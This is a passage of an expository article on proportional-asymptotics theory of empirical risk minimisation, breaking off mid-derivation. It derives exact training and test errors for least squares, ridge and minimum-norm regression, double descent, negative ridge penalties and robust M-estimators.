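# Regularised Empirical Risk Minimisation When Dimension and Sample Size Grow in Proportion: Exact Errors and Learning Guarantees

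## Empirical risk minimisation and the fixed-ratio limit

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the most common way to fit a statistical model. It means choosing the parameter values that minimise the average loss on the training data, often with an added penalty on large parameters. Least squares, maximum likelihood, the lasso and logistic regression are all examples. Most textbook theory of these methods fixes the number of parameters p and lets the sample size n go to infinity. A newer theory lets both grow, with the ratio p/n tending to a constant γ > 0. The error of the fitted model then usually stays away from zero, but it converges to a value that one can compute.

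Take n observations, each with a vector xᵢ of p features and a response yᵢ. A linear model predicts from the weighted sum xᵢᵀβ, and ERM chooses the weights by solving

β̂ = the β that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢᵀβ) + λR(β),

where ℓ is the loss, R the penalty and λ ≥ 0 its weight. Three losses cover most of what follows. With r = y − xᵀβ for the residual, they are:

- the squared loss, r²/2;
- the Huber loss, which equals r²/2 when |r| ≤ k and k|r| − k²/2 beyond that, so that a wild observation counts in proportion to its size and not to the square of its size;
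- the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·xᵀβ)), for responses y that are +1 or −1.

The ridge penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients, and the lasso penalty is the sum of their absolute values, which drives many coefficients to exactly zero. An M-estimator is any estimator that minimises a sum of losses over the observations.

The training error is the average loss of β̂ on the data used to fit it, and the test error is its expected loss on a new observation. The excess risk is the test error minus the smallest test error that any β attains. For squared error (from here on without the factor ½), the excess risk equals (β̂ − β₀)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β₀), where β₀ is the best coefficient vector and Σ = E[xxᵀ]. When the features are uncorrelated with variance one, this is the squared distance between β̂ and β₀.

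### What holds when p is fixed

Suppose the data follow y = xᵀβ₀ + ε, with an error ε that is independent of x and has mean zero and variance σ². Let p stay constant while n grows, and leave out the penalty. Then β̂ converges to β₀, which is what statisticians mean by consistency. The remaining error is of order 1/√n in each coefficient and approximately normal. Bickel (2012), in *Robustness and High Dimensional Data*, states the theorem, which is due to the statistician Peter Huber: √n(β̂ − β₀) tends to a normal distribution with covariance VΣ⁻¹, where

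V = E[ψ(ε)²] / (E[ψ′(ε)])²

and ψ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the residual. For squared loss ψ(r) = r, so V = σ². For the Huber loss ψ stops growing at ±k, which keeps V finite even when ε has infinite variance.

If the errors have density f, the formula also shows that V is smallest when ψ = −f′/f, which is maximum likelihood. This choice gives V = 1/I(f), where I(f) = ∫ f′²/f is the Fisher information. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that consistency, normality and this efficiency are the main theoretical case for maximum likelihood.

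A fourth property follows from the first. Because β̂ approaches β₀, its squared errors on the training data and on new data both tend to σ². The training error is therefore a fair estimate of the test error when there are many more observations than parameters.

### How fast may p grow?

Statisticians have long asked whether these properties hold when p is large. In *Robust Regression*, Huber (1973) let p increase with n and listed several regimes, from bounded p, through p³/n, p²/n and p/n tending to zero, to p/n merely staying below one. His expansion in powers of p/n agreed with simulations in most cases down to four observations per parameter. Others then weakened his conditions. In *Asymptotic Behavior of M-Estimators for the Linear Model*, Yohai and Maronna (1979) replaced a factor p² in his condition for normality with p^(3/2). In *Asymptotic Behavior of M-Estimators of p Regression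 Parameters when p2/n is Large*, Portnoy (1984) showed that the squared estimation error is of order p/n as long as p·log p/n tends to zero. Portnoy (1985), in *Asymptotic Behavior of M Estimators of p Regression Parameters*, obtained a normal approximation when (p·log n)^(3/2)/n tends to zero. All these positive results require p/n to tend to zero. Huber showed that when it does not, some linear combination of the least-squares coefficients fails to become normal, unless the errors are themselves normal.

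Physicists started from the fixed ratio. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, trace the work back to the 1980s, when Gardner and Derrida asked how many random points with random labels a perceptron (a classifier that thresholds a weighted sum of its inputs) can fit. It can fit about 2p, which corresponds to γ = 1/2. They used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that gives sharp formulas but no proof. Physicists soon used the same tools to derive test-error curves for a "student" model that learns from examples labelled by a "teacher". Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated both rules that the student can represent and rules that it cannot. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, point to a 1990 paper by Opper and colleagues that derived,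 in particular settings, a peak in the error of one form of least squares at γ = 1. Proofs of most of these results came much later. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, mention calculations that Kolmogorov is said to have made in the fixed-ratio limit in 1967.

### Why a fixed ratio breaks the classical results

When the features have variance one, the classical formula gives each least-squares coefficient a squared error of about σ²/n. A prediction uses all p coefficients, so the excess risk is the sum of p such errors, or about σ²p/n. With ten parameters and a thousand observations, this is a negligible 0.01σ². With five hundred parameters it is 0.5σ², and doubling both n and p does not change it.

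No individual coefficient has gone badly wrong here. Lei, Bickel and El Karoui (2016), in *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates*, note that even the largest error in any one coefficient still tends to zero. The trouble is that the coefficients themselves are small. If the signal strength s², the squared length of β₀, stays constant while p grows, a typical coefficient has size s/√p when the signal is spread evenly. Its standard error is about σ/√n. Both shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays put, and the data never come to contain enough information about each parameter to find the whole vector. (Many papers rescale the features by 1/√n, which makes the coefficients and their errors both of order one; the mathematics is the same.)

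A second effect makes σ²p/n too small. When one estimates any given coefficient, the combined error in the other p − 1 coefficients acts as additional noise. Donoho and Montanari (2013), in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*, call this leakage and prove that, for Gaussian features and smooth, strongly convex losses, it raises the variance to at least 1/(1−γ) times the classical optimum 1/I(f). Maximum likelihood therefore does not attain its classical variance, and it is also no longer the best choice of loss. For least squares, one can show the leakage without advanced tools.

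### Least squares in full

Let the features be independent standard Gaussians, let p be smaller than n − 1, and stack the feature vectors into an n × p matrix X. The least-squares solution is β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Substituting y = Xβ₀ + ε gives

β̂ − β₀ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε,

and averaging over the noise, with X held fixed, gives an expected squared length of σ² times the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹. So the problem comes down to the diagonal entries of that inverse.

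The j-th diagonal entry is one over the squared length of what remains of column j after one regresses it on the other p − 1 columns. Column j is a Gaussian vector in n dimensions, and the regression removes p − 1 of them, so the squared length of the remainder has a chi-squared distribution with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom has mean 1/(m − 2). Each diagonal entry therefore averages 1/(n − p − 1), and summing over the p coefficients gives

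expected excess risk = σ²p/(n − p − 1), which tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ).

The other p − 1 columns are unrelated to column j, but by chance they reproduce a fraction of about γ of its squared length, which is about n. Only the rest is usable for estimating βⱼ, whereas the classical calculation treats all of it as usable. Correlated Gaussian features give the same excess risk, because the inverse of their sample covariance matrix has mean n/(n − p − 1) times Σ⁻¹, and Σ then cancels. The formula for this mean appears in *Method-of-Moments Inference for GLMs and Doubly Robust Functionals under Proportional Asymptotics* (2024).

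The training error needs only a projection. The fitted values are the projection of y onto the p-dimensional space that the columns of X span, so the residuals are the part of ε that lies outside that space. *'Basic' Generalization Error Bounds for Least Squares Regression with Well-specified Models* (2021) goes through the same step. The space outside has n − p dimensions, each of which contributes σ² on average. Dividing by n gives a training error of σ²(1 − p/n), which tends to σ²(1 − γ). On a new observation the error is the noise plus the excess risk:

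test error = σ² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) = σ²/(1 − γ).

These are averages, but a single large data set gives nearly the same numbers. For Gaussian noise, the variance of the excess risk given X is 2σ⁴ times the trace of (XᵀX)⁻². That trace is a sum of p terms of order 1/n², so it goes to zero like 1/n. The trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹ also converges as n grows.

Here are the limits in units of σ²:

| γ | Training error | Test error | Test ÷ training | Excess risk | Classical excess risk, p/n |
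| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 25 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

With two observations per parameter, the test error is four times the training error, and the excess risk is double the classical figure. Huber reported a crystallographers' rule of thumb that n/p should be above 5. This means γ is below 0.2, where the classical excess risk is off by at most a fifth of the true value.

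Mourtada (2020), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that when the linear model is correct, no estimator has a smaller worst-case excess risk over all β₀ than least squares, whatever the distribution of the features. This worst-case risk is always at least σ²p/(n − p + 1), which is almost exactly the Gaussian value, so Gaussian features are close to the easiest possible. Improving on least squares requires an assumption about β₀, for instance that s² is not too large, and this is how a ridge penalty can help.

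### A limit as an approximation

The fixed-ratio limit approximates what happens at the n and p that a researcher actually has, even though nobody plans a study in which every new batch of participants comes with new variables. Lei and colleagues give the example of 50 participants and 40 variables. We can treat this study as part of a sequence with p fixed at 40 or one with p/n fixed at 0.8, and should choose the sequence whose limit is more accurate. For least squares with Gaussian features, the exact expected excess risk is 40σ²/9, or about 4.4σ². The fixed-ratio limit gives 4σ², and the classical formula gives 0.8σ².

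For other losses there is no exact formula to compare with, so Lei and colleagues ran a simulation with the Huber loss at n = 50 and p/n from 0.1 to 0.9. They compared the distribution of one estimated coefficient with its distributions in two larger problems at n = 1000, one with the same p (the classical approximation) and the other with the same p/n (the fixed-ratio approximation). With normal or moderately heavy-tailed errors, the fixed-ratio approximation was closer at every ratio. With Cauchy errors, whose variance is infinite, the classical approximation was closer at small ratios but not at large ones. The experiment was small (100 repetitions, one feature matrix per setting), but the classical approximation steadily worsened as p/n rose, while the fixed-ratio approximation hardly worsened.

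Least squares is also an easy case because its training error has a standard correction. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n gives an unbiased estimate of σ². The Huber loss and other M-estimators have no such simple correction, and the theory needs two more definitions to handle them.

### The proximal operator and the Moreau envelope

For a convex function ρ and a number b > 0, consider the problem of minimising

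ρ(x) + (x − z)²/(2b)

over x. The minimiser is the proximal operator of ρ at z, written prox(z; b). The minimum value is the Moreau envelope of ρ at z. The proximal operator moves z towards smaller values of ρ, with b setting how cheap it is to move, and the envelope is a smoothed version of ρ.

For ρ(x) = k|x| and b = 1, the envelope is exactly the Huber loss. If |z| ≤ k, the best x is 0 and the minimum is z²/2. Otherwise the best x is z moved a distance k towards zero, and the minimum is k|z| − k²/2. Huber regression is therefore the same as least squares with an adjustable outlier term for each observation and a lasso penalty on those terms, an equivalence that Donoho and Montanari develop in the 2013 paper.

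These functions enter the theory because they relate the error in fitting a point to the error in predicting it. If we fit the model without observation i, its error eᵢ in predicting yᵢ is a test error. When we put the observation back, the fit shifts to reduce the loss at that point, which raises the loss on the other data. For squared loss, moving the prediction at xᵢ by d raises the loss on the other data by a minimum of d²/(2b), where b = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ and H is the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over the other observations. The new residual rᵢ therefore minimises ρ(r) + (r − eᵢ)²/(2b), so rᵢ = prox(eᵢ; b).

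With ρ(r) = r²/2, the proximal operator is z/(1 + b), and for Gaussian features b tends to γ/(1 − γ). Each training residual is therefore (1 − γ) times the corresponding prediction error. Squaring shows that training error is (1 − γ)² times test error, which gives the factor of four at γ = 0.5. When p is fixed, b tends to zero, the proximal operator leaves its argument unchanged, and the gap between training and test error closes, as in the classical theory.

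For the Huber loss, prox(z; b) equals z/(1 + b) when |z| ≤ k(1 + b), and beyond that it moves z towards zero by the constant amount kb. An observation, however extreme, can therefore pull its own fitted value by at most kb. Shifting the fit no longer increases the objective by an exactly quadratic amount, so the leave-one-out argument becomes an approximation. Donoho and Montanari derive the same relation differently, but their proof requires strong convexity, which excludes the Huber loss. In their result, the prediction error eᵢ behaves like the noise ε plus an independent Gaussian term, whose variance is the excess risk when the features have variance one. For a general loss, this variance and b depend on each other and have to be solved for together, whereas for squared loss each can be written down separately.

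## Ridge regression and minimum-norm least squares

The least-squares excess risk σ²γ/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and once p exceeds n the matrix XᵀX has no inverse. Ridge regression avoids both problems. It picks the β that minimises

‖y − Xβ‖²/n + λ‖β‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Write Σ̂ = XᵀX/n for the sample covariance matrix of the features. Setting the gradient to zero gives β̂ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n, which exists for every λ > 0, whatever the ratio of p to n.

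Suppose again that the features are independent with variance one and that y = Xβ₀ + ε. Then

β̂ − β₀ = −λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β₀ + (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Xᵀε/n.

The first term comes from shrinking the coefficients towards zero, and the second comes from the noise. Averaging over the noise, with X held fixed, splits the excess risk into two parts:

- squared bias: λ²β₀ᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻²β₀;
- variance: (σ²/n) times the trace of Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻².

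Let d be an eigenvalue of Σ̂. The variance is σ²p/n times the average of d/(d + λ)² over all p eigenvalues. For Gaussian features, the eigenvectors of Σ̂ point in random directions, so β₀ has roughly equal components along all of them, and the squared bias is close to s² times the average of λ²/(d + λ)². We therefore only need the distribution of the eigenvalues of Σ̂ to find the error of ridge regression.

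### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The true covariance matrix here is the identity, whose eigenvalues all equal 1. When p is fixed, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ all converge to 1 as well. When p/n tends to γ, they stay spread out. Marchenko and Pastur showed in 1967 that their histogram settles on a fixed shape, which covers the interval from d₋ = (1 − √γ)² to d₊ = (1 + √γ)² and has density

√((d₊ − d)(d − d₋)) / (2πγd).

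If γ > 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because Σ̂ has rank at most n. The eigenvalues range from about 0.47 to 1.73 with ten observations per parameter, and from about 0.09 to 2.91 with two. At γ = 1, the lower end of the interval is zero.

One rarely needs the density itself. The Stieltjes transform of the law, evaluated at −λ, is the limiting average of 1/(d + λ):

m(−λ) = lim (1/p) tr (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹.

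Its derivative m′(−λ) is the limiting average of 1/(d + λ)². Since d/(d + λ)² = 1/(d + λ) − λ/(d + λ)², the two parts of the risk become

excess risk → s²λ²m′(−λ) + σ²γ[m(−λ) − λm′(−λ)].

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove this limit for any β₀ of length s. The result also holds for non-Gaussian features if they are independent and identically distributed with slightly more than four finite moments.

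### Computing m by leaving one observation out

We can find m with the same leave-one-out step that related training residuals to prediction errors. Let A = Σ̂ + λI. The trace of AA⁻¹ is p, and writing out Σ̂ as a sum over observations turns this into

(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ + λ tr A⁻¹ = p.

Let A₋ᵢ be the matrix A without the contribution of observation i, and let b = xᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹xᵢ/n. This b is defined as before, except that the matrix now includes the penalty. The Sherman–Morrison formula describes how adding a single product xᵢxᵢᵀ to a matrix changes its inverse. It gives xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ/n = b/(1 + b).

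The vector xᵢ is independent of A₋ᵢ, so b is a sum of many small terms and lies close to its mean, tr(A₋ᵢ⁻¹)/n. Removing one observation hardly changes the trace, so b is close to γm. Substituting this and dividing by p leaves an equation with one unknown:

m/(1 + γm) + λm = 1.

It is a quadratic, and its positive root is

m(−λ) = [√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ).

A rigorous proof consists mostly of bounding the two approximations. The general strategy is to write the error in terms of traces of (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ and its powers, show that the random fluctuations of these traces vanish in the limit, find the equation that their limits satisfy, and differentiate with respect to λ to get the traces of higher powers.

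When γ < 1, the root tends to 1/(1 − γ) as λ goes to zero, and the risk formula reduces to the least-squares value σ²γ/(1 − γ).

### The best penalty

Adding the two parts of the risk, each eigenvalue contributes (s²λ² + σ²γd)/(d + λ)² to the average. The derivative of this expression with respect to λ is

2d(s²λ − σ²γ)/(d + λ)³,

which is negative when λ is below σ²γ/s² and positive when it is above. The turning point does not depend on d, so the same penalty is best for every eigenvalue at once:

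λ* = σ²γ/s², with excess risk σ²γm(−λ*).

For s² = σ² = 1, the best penalty is γ. With this penalty, the excess risk is about 0.414 at γ = 0.5, 0.618 at γ = 1 and 0.781 at γ = 2. Least squares has an excess risk of 1 at γ = 0.5, so the penalty cuts this by more than half.

In the classical setting, where p is fixed, the best penalty σ²p/(ns²) tends to zero as n grows, and ridge regression becomes equivalent to least squares. When p grows in proportion to n, both the best penalty and the gain from using it approach positive constants. Regularisation therefore remains useful however large n is, because the number of coefficients to estimate grows with the number of observations.

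This value of λ also has a Bayesian justification. If the coefficients are independent Gaussian variables with variance s²/p and the noise is Gaussian, ridge regression with λ = σ²p/(ns²) computes the posterior mean of the coefficients, and no other estimator has a smaller average squared error.

*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) derives how the error of the best ridge estimator behaves as the signal strength s² grows with σ² fixed. For γ < 1, the error approaches that of least squares, so the penalty stops helping. For γ > 1, the error grows in proportion to s², and with uncorrelated features the estimator captures only a fraction 1/γ of the signal's variance. At γ = 1, the error grows like s.

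### Fitting the data exactly

When p > n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly. As λ goes to zero, ridge regression converges to the shortest of them, the minimum-norm (or "ridgeless") solution. Hastie and colleagues recall that gradient descent on the squared loss reaches the same vector if it starts from zero with small enough steps, because it never leaves the row space of X. Training a large linear model this way therefore gives the minimum-norm solution even without an explicit penalty on the norm.

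Its error is easy to derive for Gaussian features. The solution is β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, so

β̂ = Pβ₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where P projects onto the row space of X. That space is a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional one. On average it contains a fraction n/p of the squared length of β₀, and the rest is lost. The noise term has an expected squared length of σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. This is the least-squares calculation with the roles of n and p swapped, so for p > n + 1

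expected excess risk = s²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1), which tends to s²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

At γ = 2 with s² = σ² = 1, the limit is 1.5, which is worse than the error of s² = 1 from always predicting zero. Hastie and colleagues show that with uncorrelated features, the minimum-norm solution does worse than predicting zero for every γ > 1 when s² ≤ σ². When s² > σ², it does better once γ exceeds s²/(s² − σ²).

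The table gives the limiting excess risk for σ² = 1. "No penalty" means least squares below γ = 1 and the minimum-norm solution above it. Predicting zero has an excess risk of 1 when s² = 1 and 5 when s² = 5.

| γ | No penalty, s² = 1 | Best ridge, s² = 1 | No penalty, s² = 5 | Best ridge, s² = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0.59 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
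| 1 | infinite | 0.62 | infinite | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 10.09 | 0.64 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 4.25 | 4.19 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

### The peak and the second descent

Without a penalty, the error rises to a peak at γ = 1 and then falls. Hastie and colleagues credit Belkin and coauthors with pointing out this pattern, called "double descent", in neural networks and random forests in 2018. Physicists had already derived the peak for a form of least squares in 1990.

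The peak comes entirely from the variance. Without a penalty, each nonzero eigenvalue d contributes σ²/(nd) to it, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is close to (1 − √γ)², which is zero at γ = 1. A small eigenvalue means that the training data barely vary in some direction. The estimator needs a very large coefficient to fit the noise along that direction, so its predictions are far off for new observations with a sizeable component there. The same eigenvalues also make the error vary widely from one data set to the next, and *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) notes that they can dominate the upper tail of the risk.

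As γ increases past 1, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue moves away from zero again. With more columns, a shorter coefficient vector can fit the same noise, so the noise adds less error to new predictions. The bias rises because the n observations cover a smaller share of the p directions. For s² = 5 and σ² = 1, the sum of bias and variance reaches a minimum of about 3.5 near γ = 1.8, then climbs towards 5.

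In this model the error is far lower at small γ than in the second descent, so the second descent is not a reason to use more parameters than observations. But the comparison is a little artificial, because raising p here adds new true coefficients while s² stays the same. Hastie and colleagues also study a more realistic case, in which the response depends on many features and the analyst includes only some of them. Adding features then captures more of the signal, and the features left out act as extra noise.

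In one of their examples, the share of the signal that is still missing is (1 + γ)^(−a). With a = 1, s² = 5 and σ² = 1, their formula gives a lowest unpenalised error of about 4.6, near γ = 5 (counting the missing signal, but not σ²). The best unpenalised model therefore has many more parameters than observations, but it is only slightly better than predicting zero. The best ridge estimator has an error of about 4.2, near γ = 1.4.

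### Why the best penalty removes the peak

A positive λ keeps 1/(d + λ) below 1/λ, however small d becomes, so the risk at γ = 1 is finite. But a positive λ alone doesn't remove the bump. By the formula above, the variance is largest at γ = 1 + λ, where it is still about 4.5σ² for λ = 0.01. The bump disappears when the penalty varies with γ as λ* does.

This is because, under the Bayesian assumptions above, the best ridge estimator is the posterior mean, and someone with a larger sample could always discard data. For fixed p, the average error of the posterior mean therefore cannot increase with n, or equivalently, cannot decrease as γ rises. The minimum-norm solution has no such guarantee. With p = 1,000 and s² = σ² = 1, its excess risk is about 1.5 at n = 500 but becomes very large when the sample is doubled to near n = 1,000.

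The result also holds without the Bayesian assumptions. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove that the limiting risk of optimally tuned ridge regression never falls as γ rises at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. They allow correlated features, an arbitrary fixed β₀ and responses that are not linear in the features. Their proof relies on an equivalence between training on random subsamples of the data and raising the ridge penalty. λ* is unknown in practice, but Hastie and colleagues prove that, for uncorrelated features, choosing λ by cross-validation gives the same limiting risk.

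### Correlated features

When γ < 1, the excess risk of least squares does not depend on the feature covariance Σ. A penalty makes the risk depend on Σ because it shrinks some directions more than others. Let a₁, …, a_p be the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of the features along its eigenvectors, and let βⱼ be the component of β₀ along the j-th eigenvector.

The leave-one-out argument still works, and it leads to an effective penalty μ = λ(1 + b). Averaged over data sets, ridge regression multiplies βⱼ by aⱼ/(aⱼ + μ). This is what a penalty of μ would do if the sample covariance were exactly equal to Σ. The value of μ solves

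μ = λ + (μ/n) Σⱼ aⱼ/(aⱼ + μ).

With q = (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼ²/(aⱼ + μ)², the limiting risk is

excess risk = [μ² Σⱼ aⱼβⱼ²/(aⱼ + μ)² + σ²q] / (1 − q).

Dividing by 1 − q accounts for leakage between coefficients. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, proved an equivalent formula for the limit. Hastie and colleagues later added error bounds for finite n and p. For ridge regression, these bounds shrink at nearly the rate 1/√n.

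Setting λ = 0 gives μ = 0 when γ < 1, but when γ > 1 the equation still has a positive solution, which is μ = γ − 1 for uncorrelated features. The minimum-norm solution therefore shrinks the coefficients as if there were a penalty. Changing λ raises or lowers μ from this value, which is sometimes already too high.

Dobriban and Wager assume that the signal has no preferred direction, meaning that the coefficients are random with equal variances s²/p. They prove that the best penalty is then positive and equals λ* = σ²γ/s² for every Σ. The excess risk at this penalty is σ²b. Their formula for the error closely matches simulations on two covariance structures, with samples as small as 20. They also find that at γ = 1 and σ² = 1, the test error of the best ridge estimator times its squared estimation error ‖β̂ − β₀‖² equals s². Correlations that make prediction easier therefore make the coefficients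 harder to recover.

### Zero and negative penalties

The minimum-norm solution has a lower excess risk when the signal lies mainly in directions where the features vary a lot. Suppose there is no noise, γ = 2, and a quarter of the aⱼ are 5 and the rest are 1. The formula then gives an excess risk of 11% of the signal's variance if the whole signal lies in the high-variance directions, and 78% if it lies in the low-variance directions.

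In the favourable case, lowering λ to −0.15 reduces the error further, to about 10%. When λ is negative and p > n, the penalised loss has no minimum over β, but the estimator Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y is still well defined as long as −λ is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n. A negative λ enlarges the fitted coefficients, most of all in the directions in which the data vary least, and so cancels part of the built-in shrinkage.

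Wu and Xu prove what decides the sign of the best penalty for γ > 1:

- Raising λ always lowers the variance, so noise pushes the best penalty up.
- If the signal tends to be stronger where the features vary more, raising λ above zero increases the bias. With little enough noise, the best penalty is negative.
- If the signal tends to be weaker where the features vary more, the best penalty is positive even without noise.

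For γ < 1, they show that the best penalty is never negative. This fits the explanation in terms of μ, because least squares then has no built-in shrinkage for a negative penalty to cancel.

The noise level below which a negative penalty helps depends strongly on γ. In the example with variances 5 and 1 and a favourable signal, a slightly negative penalty helps at γ = 2 only if the noise variance is under about 3% of the signal's variance. At γ = 10 the threshold is about 33%, because the built-in shrinkage is much stronger. Wu and Xu's work followed an observation by Kobak and coauthors that negative penalties can be best on real data sets. Theories that assumed uncorrelated features or directionless signals could not explain this. Patil and colleagues later gave a weaker alignment condition, which covers, for example, a signal split evenly between the directions of highest and lowest variance,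 provided the noise is low.

Hastie and colleagues describe a natural setting in which the best non-negative penalty is zero, where the response depends on a few hidden variables and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of them. With many more features than observations, the measurement noise adds roughly a multiple of the identity to XXᵀ, as a ridge penalty does. In their calculations the error keeps falling as γ grows past 1, and at large γ any additional penalty increases it, even though the responses are noisy. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) explains negative penalties in the same way, as a means of removing some shrinkage when noise in the features has already shrunk the coefficients too much.

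So the second classical conclusion, that a model which fits noise exactly must predict badly, also fails in this regime. Consider 1,000 observations and 10,000 features, with variance 1,000 in 100 directions and variance 1 in the other 9,900. Let the signal lie in the first 100 directions and contribute a variance of 1 to the response, with a noise variance of 0.25. The minimum-norm solution has zero training error, and the formula gives it an excess risk of about 0.055, against 1 for predicting zero. It estimates the important directions well and spreads the noise thinly over thousands of directions that hardly affect new predictions. The best ridge penalty would still halve the excess risk, to about 0.029. Fitting the noise exactly has a cost here, but a small one. (Bounds that do not involve p at all describe when this cost vanishes, and they belong with generalisation bounds.)

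The error curve can have more than one peak when the variances are unequal. Wu and Xu plot cases in which the minimum-norm error rises and falls again beyond γ = 1, and *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) links such extra peaks to the positions of the zeros in the feature matrix.

### Better shapes of penalty

Ridge regression penalises all directions equally, and a negative λ corrects for this only crudely. Wu and Xu also consider penalties of the form λβᵀWβ. When λ is tuned and W shares its eigenvectors with Σ, the best W penalises each direction in inverse proportion to the strength of the signal there. If the coefficients are Gaussian and independent along these directions, the resulting estimator is again a posterior mean, with a positive λ. Choosing this W requires knowing how strong the signal is in each direction, so Wu and Xu suggest using a power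 of Σ instead and choosing the power by cross-validation.

Recent papers change the estimator in other ways. Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, multiplies the minimum-norm solution by a constant greater than 1 and proves that this lowers the test error when the signal aligns sufficiently with the high-variance directions. The constant stretches all directions equally, unlike a negative penalty. Freeman's theorems let p/n go to infinity, so they do not cover the fixed-ratio limit. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) studies early-stopped gradient descent with a negative shift. In a model with a few dominant directions, the error of this method is of the order of the ratio of the small eigenvalues to the large ones, whereas the error of the best negative ridge penalty is at least of the order of the square root of that ratio.

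Choosing a single λ from data raises a similar difficulty. The rule σ²γ/s² ignores how β₀ aligns with the sample covariance. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) try to account for this alignment in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*. They estimate β₀ and the noise level with a preliminary ridge regression, then solve an equation for the best penalty given those estimates. On synthetic data, their penalty came close to the lowest achievable error, and it beat an estimated version of σ²γ/s² when both p/n and the noise were high. However, their method searches only non-negative penalties, as does most ridge software according to Patil and colleagues.

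Requiring a nonnegative penalty matters most when the test data differ from the training data. Patil and colleagues prove that a negative penalty can then be best even with uncorrelated features, or with fewer parameters than observations. For example, if the true coefficients are twice as large in the test population, enlarging the fitted coefficients improves the predictions. In an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they used ridge regression to predict the digit's value and removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0 after they removed two and −0.48 after they removed three.

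## Robust regression without a penalty

Robust regression replaces the squared loss with one that grows more slowly for large errors r, such as the Huber loss or the absolute value |r| used in least absolute deviations. Without a penalty, the estimator minimises Σᵢ ρ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ) for some convex loss ρ. We assume γ < 1 until we add a penalty at the end of this section.

El Karoui, Bean, Bickel, Lim and Yu studied these estimators at a fixed ratio in *On robust regression with high-dimensional predictors* (2013) and found that each coefficient estimate is still centred on the truth and approximately normal, but has a larger variance than Huber's classical formula predicts. For least absolute deviations with Gaussian errors and γ = 0.5, the classical formula gives an excess risk of 0.79σ², but the true limit is 1.49σ². The difference comes from an extra Gaussian noise term, which the Fisher information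 of the errors does not account for. The size of this term depends jointly on the loss, the error distribution and γ.

Their argument was heuristic, backed by simulations. Two independent proofs appeared in late 2013. One is the paper by Donoho and Montanari from the first section. The other, El Karoui's *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (2013), made the original argument rigorous. That argument removes one observation and then one feature, an idea physicists call the cavity method.

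### Leaving out one observation

Let the features be independent standard Gaussians, and let ψ be the derivative of ρ. Rotating the features does not change their distribution, so the error vector β̂ − β₀ points in a uniformly random direction, as Bickel notes, and we only need to find its length. Let e² be the limit of its squared length, which is also the excess risk.

Fit the model without observation i and call the result β̂₋ᵢ. Its error in predicting yᵢ is

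uᵢ = εᵢ − xᵢᵀ(β̂₋ᵢ − β₀).

Since xᵢ is independent of β̂₋ᵢ, the last term is Gaussian with a variance close to e². The prediction error therefore behaves like

u = ε + eZ,

where Z is standard normal and independent of ε. The term eZ is the extra Gaussian noise, and it collects the errors in all p coefficients.

Adding observation i back to the data shifts the fit and shrinks the prediction error uᵢ to the residual rᵢ ≈ prox(uᵢ; b). This relation is exact for squared loss. For other losses, b = xᵢᵀH₋ᵢ⁻¹xᵢ, where H = Σⱼ ψ′(rⱼ)xⱼxⱼᵀ is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective and H₋ᵢ leaves out observation i. All the b's are close to the trace of H⁻¹, so the same value can be used for every observation.

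That leaves two unknowns, e and b. The first equation comes from the trace of HH⁻¹, which is p. Writing H as a sum over observations gives

Σᵢ ψ′(rᵢ)xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ = p,

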